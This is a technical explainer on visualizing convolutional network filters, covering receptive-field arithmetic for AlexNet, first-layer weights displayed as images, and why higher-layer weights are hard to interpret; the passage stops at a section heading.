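# Visualizing convolutional filters: first-layer weights and image patches for higher layers

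## Filters, feature maps and receptive fields

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that recognizes images by passing them through a series of layers. The early layers consist mostly of *filters*, small arrays of numbers that slide across the layer's input and give one output number at each position. The numbers in a filter, called its weights, start out random, and training adjusts them over many labelled photographs until the network's answers are mostly right. The trained network has hundreds or thousands of filters, with no record of what any of them is for. Filter visualization is the attempt to find out, with pictures, what kind of input each filter responds to. The method depends on what the filter takes as its input, which changes after the first layer.

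### What a convolutional layer computes

A colour photograph reaches the network as three grids of numbers, called *channels*, one each for red, green and blue. A first-layer filter covers a small square window and has one weight for each pixel of the window in each channel. In an example from *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (Le and Borji, 2017), a 5×5 filter has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products, which gives the dot product of the filter and the image patch it covers. It then adds a learned number, the *bias*, which is the same at every position.

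Suppose a 3×3 filter on a greyscale image has weights of −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right. If a patch is dark on the left (0.2) and light on the right (0.8), each row contributes 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the dot product is 1.8. The mirror image of that patch gives −1.8. An evenly lit patch gives 0 because the positive and negative weights cancel. Adding a bias of −0.5 changes these three results to 1.3, −2.3 and −0.5.

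The *rectifier*, max(0, x), then keeps positive totals and sets negative ones to zero. Its output, the *activation*, is 1.3 for the first patch and 0 for the other two. The activation therefore does not distinguish the even patch from the reversed edge, although their dot products were far apart. The negative bias works as a threshold, so a faint edge with a dot product below 0.5 would also give zero.

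For a filter with weights $w$ and bias $b$ on an input $I$, the activation at column $x$ and row $y$ is

$$a(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b+\sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_{c,u,v}\, I_{c,\,sx+u,\,sy+v}\Big)$$

where $c$ runs over the channels and $u$ and $v$ over the window. The number $s$ is the *stride*, the distance the filter moves between one position and the next. At stride 1 it stops at every pixel, at stride 4 at every fourth pixel along each axis. The grid of activations that one filter produces for one image is its *feature map*. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the width of the map: a filter of width $k$ on an input of width $i$, with $p$ zeros of *padding* along each edge, produces $\lfloor (i+2p-k)/s \rfloor + 1$ positions. They also note that signal processing distinguishes this operation (cross-correlation) from convolution proper, a difference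 that stops mattering once the network learns its filters.

A filter uses the same weights everywhere in the image, so if it responds to a dark-to-light edge in one corner, it responds to the same edge anywhere else. All the neurons in a feature map therefore favour the same kind of pattern, as *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) points out. So it makes sense to treat a filter and its feature map as one *unit*, and to call a single number in the grid "the unit at a position". Many papers call a filter a "kernel", and some count every position as a separate neuron.

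A *max pooling* layer, which has no weights, follows some convolutional layers. It slides a window across each feature map separately and passes on only the largest activation in the window, discarding that activation's exact position within the window. With a stride of 2, the output map is about half as wide as the input map.

The second convolutional layer takes these reduced feature maps as its input channels. Each of its filters has one slice of weights per map. The network slides each slice over its map and sums the results across the maps, so the formula above still holds, with more terms in the sum over $c$.

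### AlexNet

Most early studies of filters used AlexNet or a close copy of it. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described this image classifier in 2012 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained it on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images from the web. Their winning entry in that year's ImageNet competition averaged the predictions of seven networks. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2%.

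The network has five convolutional layers, each followed by a rectifier, with max pooling after the first, second and fifth. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every neuron takes input from the entire previous layer. The last layer gives a score for each category. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose the rectifier for speed. A small test network with rectifiers reached 25% training error six times faster than the same network with tanh, an S-shaped function that was then a standard choice.

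| Layer | Window | Stride | Channels per filter | Units | Feature map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11×11 | 4 | 3 | 96 | 55×55 |
| pool1 | 3×3 | 2 | – | 96 | 27×27 |
| conv2 | 5×5 | 1 | 48 | 256 | 27×27 |
| pool2 | 3×3 | 2 | – | 256 | 13×13 |
| conv3 | 3×3 | 1 | 256 | 384 | 13×13 |
| conv4 | 3×3 | 1 | 192 | 384 | 13×13 |
| conv5 | 3×3 | 1 | 192 | 256 | 13×13 |
| pool5 | 3×3 | 2 | – | 256 | 6×6 |

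The feature-map sizes come from *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), who trained the same architecture a second time on photographs of places.

The depths of 48 and 192 result from a hardware limit. One graphics card of the time had too little memory for the whole network, so Krizhevsky and colleagues divided each layer's filters between two cards. Filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers take input only from the half of the previous layer's maps stored on their own card, while filters in the third layer take input from all 256.

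AlexNet has 650,000 neurons if every position counts as one, but its convolutional layers have only 1,376 filters, and this is the number that matters for visualizing each filter. Because filters share weights across positions, the network has far fewer parameters than connections. Krizhevsky and colleagues' slides on the network list 60 million parameters and 630 million connections. By the sizes in the table, the convolutional filters account for about 2.3 million of the parameters, and nearly all the rest are in the fully connected layers.

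Copies of AlexNet differ in small ways, including the width of the input. The original paper gives a width of 224 pixels, but an 11×11 filter with stride 4 and no padding has only 54 positions across 224 pixels, one short of the 55 in the table. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) uses a public reimplementation that takes 227 pixels, which gives exactly 55. Yu and colleagues kept 224 and added two pixels of padding on each side, which also gives 55. They also left out a normalization step from the original.

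### How much of the image can affect a unit

A unit in conv1 depends on an 11×11 patch of the image. A unit in a higher layer takes input from only 3×3 or 5×5 positions in the layer below, but each of those positions depends on its own patch of the image, and neighboring patches only partly overlap. The region of the image that can affect a unit, called its *receptive field*, therefore grows from layer to layer. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) traces the term to neurophysiology, and Le and Borji attribute its wide use in that field to Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex.

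Researchers use the term "effective receptive field" inconsistently. Le and Borji use it for the region of the image, and reserve "receptive field" for the window on the layer directly below. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, use "effective receptive field" for only the part of that image region that has a real influence on the unit.

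The size follows from the architecture alone. Let $r_l$ be the width of the receptive field in layer $l$, and let $j_l$ be the spacing in image pixels between the receptive fields of neighbouring positions. For the image itself both are 1. If layer $l$ has a window of width $k_l$ and a stride of $s_l$, then

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,j_{l-1}, \qquad j_l = j_{l-1}\,s_l.$$

The window takes in $k_l$ neighbouring positions of the layer below. The first covers $r_{l-1}$ pixels, and the receptive field of each of the other $k_l - 1$ lies $j_{l-1}$ pixels further along, adding that many new pixels. One step in layer $l$ equals $s_l$ steps in the layer below, so the spacing between receptive fields is multiplied by $s_l$. Pooling layers follow the same rule as convolutions. The rectifier acts on one number at a time, like a window of width 1, so it changes neither the receptive field size nor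 the spacing.

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, solve the recursion and get a single expression for a network of $L$ layers:

$$r_L = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big((k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i\Big).$$

For AlexNet the recursion gives the following widths in pixels. The last column repeats the calculation with pooling windows of 2×2.

| Layer | Calculation | Receptive field | Spacing | With 2×2 pooling |
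|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 1 + 10 × 1 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| pool1 | 11 + 2 × 4 | 19 | 8 | 15 |
| conv2 | 19 + 4 × 8 | 51 | 8 | 47 |
| pool2 | 51 + 2 × 8 | 67 | 16 | 55 |
| conv3 | 67 + 2 × 16 | 99 | 16 | 87 |
| conv4 | 99 + 2 × 16 | 131 | 16 | 119 |
| conv5 | 131 + 2 × 16 | 163 | 16 | 151 |
| pool5 | 163 + 2 × 16 | 195 | 32 | 167 |

Most of the growth in receptive field size comes from the strides. A 3×3 filter applied directly to the image has a receptive field 3 pixels wide. In conv3, a filter of the same size adds 32 pixels to the width, because neighbouring positions in its input are 16 pixels apart. Le and Borji give a more extreme example, a network for estimating human poses. In its last layers, the spacing is 8 pixels, so each of three 11×11 filters adds 80 pixels, and the final receptive field is 400 pixels wide.

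Published receptive field sizes for AlexNet disagree, and the last column of the table shows why. Zhou et al., Girshick et al. and Araujo et al. all give 195 pixels for pool5. Yu et al. list 11, 15, 47, 55, 87, 119, 151 and 167, which are the sizes that 2×2 pooling produces. They state a 2×2 window only for VGG, the deeper network they compare with AlexNet, so the 2×2 window for their AlexNet is an inference from these numbers. The discrepancy is easy to miss because 2×2 and 3×3 windows with stride 2 give feature maps of the same size. But pool5 patches cut out at 167 pixels from a network with 3×3 pooling would be 28 pixels too narrow.

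Cutting out a patch also requires knowing its location. Padding shifts a receptive field without changing its size. Using the values Araujo and colleagues calculate for AlexNet, the field of a pool5 unit at position $u$ along one axis, counting from 0, runs from pixel $32u - 64$ to pixel $32u + 130$. In an image 227 pixels wide, only the third and fourth of the six positions along each axis have fields wholly inside the image, which leaves four of the 36 positions in the 6×6 map. The fields of the other 32 extend into the padding, which contains no image pixels.

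*Size Matters* (2021) describes the receptive field as an upper bound on the area from which one output position can integrate information. The region that measurably changes a unit's activation, called its empirical receptive field, is usually smaller. Araujo and colleagues calculate receptive field sizes of 212 pixels for the 16-layer VGG network, 483 for the 50-layer ResNet and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. They note that in the most recent networks on their list, the receptive field usually covers the entire input image. In such a network, a patch defined by the receptive field of a top unit is the whole image.

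### Colours in the first layer, filter outputs above it

The receptive field determines which pixels can affect a unit, and the weights determine how they affect it. A conv1 filter has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, with one each for red, green and blue at every pixel in its window. Unlike the filters in higher layers, it therefore has the same format as a small colour image.

A conv2 filter has 5 × 5 × 48 = 1,200 weights. The 48 weights at each position multiply the outputs of 48 different first-layer filters, so they cannot be displayed as a colour. A large weight on one channel means that the unit's total rises where the corresponding conv1 filter has a high activation, which is informative only to someone who knows what that conv1 filter responds to. Conv3 filters have 256 channels and 2,304 weights, and each channel is the output of a conv2 filter that itself combines 48 conv1 outputs. Yu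 and colleagues conclude that the filters of higher layers cannot be shown directly in pixel space.

Girshick and colleagues described two methods for visualizing convolutional filters that became standard. For the first layer, researchers display the weights as small images, which show oriented edges and opposing colours. For a unit in a higher layer, they run a large set of image regions through the network and display those that activate the unit most.

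## First-layer weights shown as pictures

The weights of a first-layer filter, shown as a small colour image, resemble the patch that activates the filter most, if all the patches compared have the same contrast. Both the resemblance and the need for equal contrast follow from the dot product that the filter computes.

### The weights as a template

Write the pixel values of a patch as one long list $x$, and the filter's weights in the same order as $w$. Krizhevsky and colleagues subtracted the average of the training images from every input, so each value in $x$ is a deviation from the average, negative where the patch is darker. The length of the list, $\|x\|=\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}$, then measures the contrast of the patch. Before the rectifier, the filter's output is $w\cdot x+b$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts a ceiling on the first term:

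$$w\cdot x=\|w\|\,\|x\|\cos\alpha\;\le\;\|w\|\,\|x\|$$

Here $\alpha$ is the angle between $w$ and $x$ as vectors. The two sides are equal only when $\alpha$ is zero, that is, when $x$ is a positive multiple of $w$. So among all patches of the same contrast, the one with the same pattern as the weights gives the highest total. The bias shifts every total by the same amount and the rectifier never reverses the order of two totals, so no other patch of that contrast gives a higher activation.

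The table shows the response of the earlier 3×3 edge filter, with three identical rows (−1, 0, 1), to five patches. Slashes separate the rows of each patch.

| Patch | Pixel values | Contrast | $w\cdot x$ | Activation if $b=-4.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching edge | −1 0 1 / −1 0 1 / −1 0 1 | 2.45 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Same edge turned 45° | 0 1 1 / −1 0 1 / −1 −1 0 | 2.45 | 4 | 0 |
| Same edge turned 90° | 1 1 1 / 0 0 0 / −1 −1 −1 | 2.45 | 0 | 0 |
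| 45° edge, contrast doubled | 0 2 2 / −2 0 2 / −2 −2 0 | 4.90 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Matching edge plus 90° edge | 0 1 2 / −1 0 1 / −2 −1 0 | 3.46 | 6 | 1.5 |

The first three patches have equal contrast. The matching edge scores 6, the maximum at that contrast, since $\|w\|\,\|x\|=\sqrt6\times\sqrt6$. The edge still scores 4 when turned by 45 degrees and reaches 0 only at 90 degrees. The response falls gradually as the edge turns, and the picture shows where it peaks.

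The ranking can change when contrast varies. The 45-degree edge at double contrast scores 8, more than the matching edge. Photographs contain both faint and strong edges, so the dataset patches that activate a first-layer filter most may match its weights rather poorly. The picture shows the best pattern at a fixed contrast, but many other patterns can produce a strong response.

The last patch in the table, the sum of the matching edge and the 90-degree edge, also reaches 6. It looks like a strong diagonal edge, but the 90-degree part adds nothing to the total. A first-layer filter in AlexNet computes a single weighted sum of 363 pixel values, so the patch can change in 362 independent ways without affecting the response.

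The picture also leaves out the bias, so two filters with identical pictures can differ in how selective they are. With a bias of −4.5, the filter responds to the matching edge but gives 0 for the 45-degree edge of the same contrast. With a bias of 0, it responds to both.

The best patch is slightly different if contrast is instead limited at each pixel separately, so that no pixel can be brighter than white or darker than black. Each pixel is then as bright as possible where the weight is positive and as dark as possible where it is negative. The patch has the layout of the weights without their intermediate shades.

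### From weights to a picture

Weights can be negative and screen brightness cannot, so the weights need rescaling first. One method maps zero to mid-grey. If $M$ is the largest absolute weight, the brightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white) is

$$v=\tfrac12+\frac{w}{2M}$$

When zero is drawn as mid-grey, lighter pixels have positive weights and darker ones have negative weights. Another common method subtracts the smallest weight and divides by the range, so that the picture always runs from full black to full white. This moves the zero point. In a filter with weights from −0.2 to 1, a weight of zero has a brightness of 0.17, so pixels that don't affect the filter's output look as if they have negative weights.

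A more important choice is whether to scale all the filters in a layer together or each one separately. Suppose one filter has the weights −1, 0 and 1 from the example, and another has −0.1, 0 and 0.1 in the same places. If we scale them together, the second filter's columns have brightnesses of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, so it looks almost blank. If we scale them separately, both run from black to white and their pictures are identical, although the first filter responds ten times as strongly to the same patch. Separate scaling would also make a filter with tiny random weights look like vivid noise. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, scale each filter separately in their main comparison of three networks, which makes the shapes easy to compare but hides the differences in strength.

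In a colour picture, the three weights at each pixel become its red, green and blue values. Red in the picture means that red light raises the filter's weighted sum and green and blue light lower it. If the three weights are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, a white surface, which is bright in all three channels, lowers the sum. The weights can also be shown as a separate grey picture for each channel. Where the three grey pictures are nearly the same, the filter responds to brightness and ignores colour. Fleuret's lecture handout *Looking at parameters* shows both versions for 20 first-layer filters from a public copy of AlexNet, which has 64 such filters instead of the original's 96. The handout describes one filter as responding to a round green spot on red and another as responding to a diagonal red strip on blue.

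### Edges, stripes and colours

Most first-layer filters in networks trained on photographs fall into two families. The first consists of edges and stripes at various angles that resemble *Gabor functions*. A Gabor function is a pattern of parallel stripes that fades out with distance from its centre. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) gives the formula, here with $u$ and $v$ as the pixel coordinates:

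$$G(u,v)=A\exp\!\left(-\frac{u^2+v^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}(u\cos\theta+v\sin\theta)-\phi\right)$$

The cosine produces stripes with a period of $\lambda$ pixels and an orientation set by $\theta$. The exponential makes the stripes fade away from the centre, more slowly when $\sigma$ is larger, and $A$ scales the whole pattern. The phase $\phi$ shifts the stripes sideways. At $\phi=0$ a bright bar runs through the centre, and at $\phi=\pi/2$ the centre lies on the boundary between dark and light, so the filter detects edges. One of the settings in that paper has $\sigma=2.2$ and $\lambda=5.66$. The dark stripes on either side of the central bar then have 44% of its strength, and the next bright stripes have under 4%, so the result looks like a single bar with dark flanks. The 3×3 edge filter also fits the formula, with $\theta=0$, $\lambda=4$, $\phi=\pi/2$ and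 a $\sigma$ so large that the fading is negligible. Neuroscientists had used Gabor functions to model simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex, before the functions were used in machine vision.

Filters in the second family contrast colours. They show a blob of one colour on another, or two halves in roughly complementary colours, usually with little fine detail.

Krizhevsky and colleagues describe AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters as a variety of frequency- and orientation-selective patterns, along with coloured blobs. They trained the network on two graphics cards and found that the filters on one card were largely insensitive to colour, while those on the other were largely specific to it. This division appeared in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, although which card held the colour-specific filters sometimes changed.

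This division probably arises because second-layer filters take input only from their own card, so two first-layer filters can combine there only if they share a card. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, suggest a feedback loop in which one card starts with slightly more colour filters, its second layer learns to use colour, and training then favours still more colour filters on that card. They found the same division when they retrained AlexNet, when they split the first few layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained those networks on photographs of places. In a small network with a first layer split four ways, the branches also divided by frequency: one had fine black-and-white patterns, one had medium and mostly black-and-white patterns, one had medium colour patterns, and one had coarse colour patterns.

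The first layer of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier from Google, has no such split and contains the same two families side by side. According to Dynamically Typed, a machine-learning newsletter, 85% of the filters in this layer detect either lines or contrasting colours. Many of them look messier than those of other networks.

### Zeiler and Fergus's diagnosis of AlexNet

Pictures of the first layer can also show that training has gone wrong. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, saw a few filters dominate the rest while an AlexNet-like network was training. By the inequality above, a filter's highest possible total at a given contrast is proportional to $\|w\|$, so a filter with very large weights can produce very large activations. They corrected this by scaling down any filter whose root-mean-square weight, $\|w\|/\sqrt n$ for a filter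 with $n$ weights, exceeded 0.1, so that it equalled 0.1. For a 7×7 filter on a colour image, which has 147 weights, this limits $\|w\|$ to about 1.2. They call this step crucial, especially in the first layer, where the pixel values run from about −128 to 128.

The cap multiplies all the weights of a filter by the same number, so the filter's pattern does not change. If each filter is scaled separately for display, its picture is the same before and after the cap. The problem is visible only when all the filters share one scale.

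Zeiler and Fergus then examined the filters of AlexNet itself and found two faults. The first layer had very fine and very coarse patterns, with little between them. The second layer, which they visualized by projecting activations back to pixels, showed *aliasing*, false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart. AlexNet's first layer samples every 4 pixels, so stripes with a period of 5 pixels produce a feature map with a period of 20 pixels, a coarse pattern that is not in the image. Sampling every 2 pixels preserves the correct period.

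Zeiler and Fergus replaced AlexNet's 11×11 filters at stride 4 with 7×7 filters at stride 2. The new filters had more distinct patterns, fewer of them were "dead", and the aliasing in the second layer disappeared. The smaller stride requires more computation because the first feature maps grow from 55×55 to 110×110 positions.

The revised network was also more accurate than Zeiler and Fergus's own replication of AlexNet. Validation error fell from 40.5% to 38.4% for the network's best guess, and from 18.1% to 16.5% for its best five. The first layer does not account for all of this improvement, since the revised network also has a stride of 2 in its second layer and full connections where AlexNet had divided ones. Widening the third, fourth and fifth layers of the revised network lowered the five-guess error by another half point, to 16.0%, so changes to higher layers did affect accuracy.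 The pictures revealed a real fault in the sampling, but the results tables do not show how much that fault had reduced accuracy, because none of the networks in them differs from the replication only in its first layer.

Smaller filters show less detail as pictures. Fleuret's handout shows the 32 first-layer filters of LeNet, a small network for reading handwritten digits, and at 5×5 pixels they still look like edges in different orientations. VGG uses 3×3 filters from the first layer on. A colour filter of that size has 27 weights, and its window is too narrow for one full cycle of the 5.66-pixel stripes described above. Filters this small can distinguish a few orientations, but with a lot of overlap, as the scores of 6 and 4 in the example show. A network like this needs several layers to detect the patterns that AlexNet detects with one filter. With 3×3 windows at stride 1, the receptive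 field reaches a width of 11 pixels only in the fifth layer, where the weights no longer apply directly to pixels.

### How much the first layer reveals about the network

First-layer pictures from different networks tend to look alike. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) states that trained first layers often become detectors for oriented edges and blobs regardless of the task. If that is right, the pictures show little about what a particular network does.

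Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, offer an explanation for networks trained by contrastive learning. This method uses no labels. The network sees two altered copies of each image, and training pulls its outputs for the two copies together while pushing the outputs for different images apart. They trained networks with a single convolutional layer of 256 filters, each 11×11 pixels. The network averages each feature map over all positions and combines the averages into 32 output numbers. They used three collections of photographs and six of synthetic images (fractal noise and overlapping random shapes). When shifted crops were the only alteration, the filters became sinusoids, stripes that do not fade out, on every dataset.

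They also prove that sinusoids are the best filters for this architecture when images are altered in certain ways and image statistics are the same at every position. The average response to a stripe filter measures how much of one frequency an image contains. Shifting the image hardly changes that amount, so the original and shifted images get similar outputs. The amounts of different frequencies are also nearly independent of one another across images, so each additional frequency helps to tell images apart. The proof doesn't require images to contain objects, and the fractal noise contained none.

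The theory extends to colour. In natural images, the red, green and blue values rise and fall together. The combinations that vary separately are approximately grey, red against green, and blue against yellow. In networks trained on colour photographs, each sinusoid was sensitive to only one of these combinations, which matches the colour contrasts that researchers see in larger networks.

Training does affect the filters somewhat. When Torralba and Weiss added flips, crops of random size and shape, and stronger colour changes, the filters became much more localized, presumably because such filters give more similar outputs for the two copies of an image. Their proofs cover only very simple networks, so they make the similarity of first layers in deep networks less surprising but don't fully explain it.

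A more direct test is to change what a network relies on and see whether its first layer changes. Kihara and colleagues did this with ResNet-34, a 34-layer network with 64 first-layer filters. They took a network trained on recordings from an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness and so picks out contours. They then trained other networks on ordinary colour photographs to imitate that network's predictions, using either the predictions alone or a mix of predictions and correct labels. The table compares these networks with one trained only on labels. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when its shape and texture conflict. The other two measures, calculated over all 64 filters, are the similarity between a filter's colour channels and the similarity between neighbouring weights.

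| ResNet-34 trained on | Channel similarity | Neighbour similarity | Shape bias | Accuracy, colour | Accuracy, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.549 | 0.391 | 0.212 | 73.9% | 62.4% |
| Labels and imitation | 0.544 | 0.398 | 0.375 | 69.7% | 64.6% |
| Imitation only | 0.747 | 0.575 | 0.487 | 53.5% | 52.6% |

The network with mixed training relies much less on colour than the ordinary network. Removing colour lowers its accuracy by about 5 points, compared with 11.5 for the ordinary network. Its shape bias is also clearly higher. Despite these differences in behaviour, the two networks' first-layer measures differ by less than 0.01. Kihara and colleagues think that the labels determined the first layer and that the change in behaviour is spread over the rest of the network. The network trained by imitation alone does have visibly smoother filters, so a large enough change in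 training can affect the first layer.

Kihara and colleagues also show a few selected filters from each network. Those from the two imitating networks look smoother than those from the ordinary one, but for the mixed network, the averages over all 64 filters do not show this difference. They note that individual filters and averages may not agree, which is a good reason to display the whole layer.

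*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares an untrained network with random weights to four networks, each trained with a different learning rule on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. The first-layer filters of all five showed patches of contrasting colour and no clear Gabor patterns. A score for how strongly one frequency dominates a filter averaged 1.99 for standard training and 1.73 for random weights, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 within each network. Coloured patches in a small filter are therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything.

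### Patch embeddings in vision transformers

Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks for many purposes, also start with weights that apply to pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches and multiplies each patch by a learned matrix, the *patch embedding*. This is a convolution with a stride equal to the width of its window. With patches of 16×16 pixels, each output number has 768 weights, and the template argument still applies. But no rectifier follows, so the next layer can combine the outputs almost freely, which makes it less clear that we should look at each output separately.

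Nordström et al. (2025), in *Quick ViTs*, display the first 16 principal components of the filters, the weighted combinations that capture the most variation among them. A component may not look like any single filter. Nordström et al. report that the patch-embedding filters of DINOv2 and DeiT III look qualitatively different. DINOv2 was trained without labels and DeiT III with them, which may explain the difference. However, the comparison is by eye, and the two models were also trained on different images.

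### What the next layer does with a filter

Even a clean picture of a filter covers only the first step of the computation. In InceptionV1 and other image networks, nearly every Gabor filter has a partner with the same weights and opposite signs. Such pairs are useful because a filter $w$ gives 0 for the reverse of its own edge, and its partner $-w$ responds to exactly the edges that $w$ misses. If the biases are zero, the sum of the two activations is

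$$\max(0,\,w\cdot x)+\max(0,\,-w\cdot x)=|w\cdot x|$$

which is the same for both edges. Some units in InceptionV1's second layer add up pairs in this way and respond to an edge whichever side is dark. The picture of either first-layer filter shows a definite dark side, a distinction that these second-layer units discard.

AlexNet normalizes the first layer's activations before they reach the second layer. It divides each activation by $(2+10^{-4}S)^{0.75}$, where $S$ is the sum of the squared activations, at the same position, of the filter and its four neighbours in the layer's numbering. Suppose a filter has an activation of 100. If its four neighbours are at 0, the second layer receives about 44. If they are also at 100, it receives about 23. The numbering is arbitrary and fixed before training, so a filter's picture doesn't show which other filters can weaken its output.

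To find out which first-layer filters in InceptionV1 work together, Voss and colleagues had to look at the weights between the first two layers. They took the absolute values of these weights and extracted the main patterns in which filters connect to which second-layer units. The strongest pattern separated colour filters from black-and-white ones, and the next appeared to follow frequency. Colour and black-and-white filters therefore mostly feed different second-layer units, even though every second-layer unit can receive input from both.

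## Why the weights of higher layers are hard to read

All 1,200 weights of a conv2 filter in AlexNet are available to inspect, and together with the first layer they determine how the unit responds to every possible image. It is still hard to work out from the weights which images activate the unit, for two reasons. First, the weights apply to the outputs of other filters instead of to pixels. Second, the rectifiers and pooling between the layers change the effect of each pixel from one image to the next, so no single picture can serve as the unit's template.

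### Weights without labels

Each 5×5 slice of a conv2 filter shows where in the window an earlier feature raises or lowers the unit's total, but not what that feature looks like.

Units with identical weight slices can detect different shapes, depending on what the earlier filters detect. Suppose a unit has large positive weights at the top of the window for one channel, at the bottom for a second, on the left for a third and on the right for a fourth. If the four earlier filters detect arcs that bulge away from the centre, the unit detects circles. If the arcs bulge towards the centre, it detects four-pointed stars. If the top and bottom filters detect horizontal lines and the left and right filters detect vertical lines, it detects squares.

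The channel numbers don't help explain the weights either. The input's red, green and blue channels come in a fixed order, but the order of learned channels depends on the random starting weights, so channel 17 in one network has no particular relation to channel 17 in another.

The simplest way to display the slices is to draw each one as a small grey picture. Fleuret does this for the version of AlexNet with 64 first-layer filters. Its second layer has 192 filters with 64 slices each, or 12,288 pictures, of which the handout shows 300. Fleuret finds it difficult to tell from these what the units do. The second layer of LeNet has only 2,048 slices, but they are also harder to interpret than first-layer filters. The third layer of the original AlexNet would need 98,304 pictures of nine pixels each.

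Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, reduce the number of pictures by using a form of matrix factorization to combine a filter's many input channels into three groups. They draw the groups in red, green and blue, so each filter becomes one colour picture again, but the colours now stand for groups of earlier filters. These pictures reveal spatial patterns, such as the horizontal bands that fill the last layers of networks that end by averaging each feature map over all positions. Voss and colleagues recommend the pictures as a quick check that a filter has learned something, but note that they show little about its role in the network.

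### A different template for each image

Labels for the earlier filters would not be enough to draw a higher unit as a picture. For example, the second-layer unit described earlier adds the rectified outputs of the 3×3 edge filter $w$ and its opposite $-w$, with all biases at zero. The last column of the table shows what we would predict if we first added the two filters and used their sum as a template.

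| Patch | Filter $w$ | Filter $-w$ | Second-layer unit | Prediction from the summed filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark to light | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Light to dark | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Even | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit responds to both edges, but $w+(-w)$ is zero at every pixel. The summed picture is therefore a blank grey square, which would suggest that the unit responds to nothing.

A blank picture looks suspicious, but a misleading picture can also look normal. If the unit gives $w$ a weight of 1 and $-w$ a weight of 0.5, the sum is $0.5w$, which looks like a faint dark-to-light edge. This picture predicts a response of −3 to the reversed edge, but the unit's actual response is 3.

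The problem comes from the rectifier, which sets different filters to zero for different images. For any one image, we can note which first-layer filters are active and drop the rest. What remains is an ordinary weighted sum of pixels, with the template

$$t(x)=\sum_k v_k\,m_k(x)\,w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the $k$-th first-layer filter, $v_k$ is the unit's weight on it, and $m_k(x)$ is 1 if the filter is active for image $x$ and 0 if it is not. In the example with equal weights, the template is $w$ for the dark-to-light edge and $-w$ for the reverse. The summed picture is what the formula gives when every $m_k$ is 1. No image produces that case here, because $w$ and $-w$ are never active together.

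Max pooling increases the number of templates because it places each first-layer filter at the position where its activation is largest, and that position varies from image to image. In AlexNet, a conv2 unit has 1,200 inputs from the pooled maps. Each input is either zero or comes from one of nine positions, so it has ten possible states (ignoring the normalization step). Many combinations can't occur because neighbouring windows overlap, but the number of possible templates is still enormous and grows with every layer.

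### Adding up lower-layer filters

Despite these problems, some early work visualized second-layer units as sums of first-layer filters. In *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007) trained a two-layer network on unlabeled 14×14 patches of natural photographs. Its 400 first-layer filters looked like Gabor functions. For each second-layer unit, they summed these filters, weighted by the unit's connections to them, and displayed the result next to the few most strongly connected filters. The pictures showed long contours, corners and junctions.

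Lee and colleagues also checked the units' responses to angles made of two lines, varying the orientation of each line. For the four typical units they display, the response peaked when the lines matched the unit's strongest first-layer filters. The sums probably worked well here because training had pushed the network towards sparse activity. Most second-layer weights were very small and only a few were strongly positive or negative, so there was little to cancel out.

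In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues tested the method on networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of photographs. They point out that it has no rule for how many filters to include, that summing only the strongest few can be misleading, and that it leaves out the nonlinearity. In their own tests, they chose by eye to include 100 filters. They compared the sums with activation maximization, which adjusts an image's pixels to raise a unit's activation. By eye, the sums seemed to contain only parts of the patterns that activation maximization found.

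Erhan and colleagues also worked out when a sum should be a good guide. Their networks used the sigmoid $\sigma$, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of the rectifier. The effect of a small change in the pixels on a second-layer unit is then

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}=\sum_k v_k\,\sigma'(w_k\cdot x)\,w_k$$

where $h$ is the unit's total. In the middle of its range the sigmoid has a nearly constant slope $\sigma'$. If all the first-layer units stay in that range, every filter counts about equally and the expression points roughly along the plain sum $\sum_k v_k w_k$. A rectifier has a slope of either 0 or 1, which turns the expression into the image-dependent template above.

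The pair of opposite edges also behaves differently with sigmoids. With zero biases, $\sigma(w\cdot x)+\sigma(-w\cdot x)$ is always 1, so the unit ignores the edge and the blank picture is correct. The early tests on sigmoid networks are therefore weak evidence of how well sums work for AlexNet.

### Reading weights between labelled features

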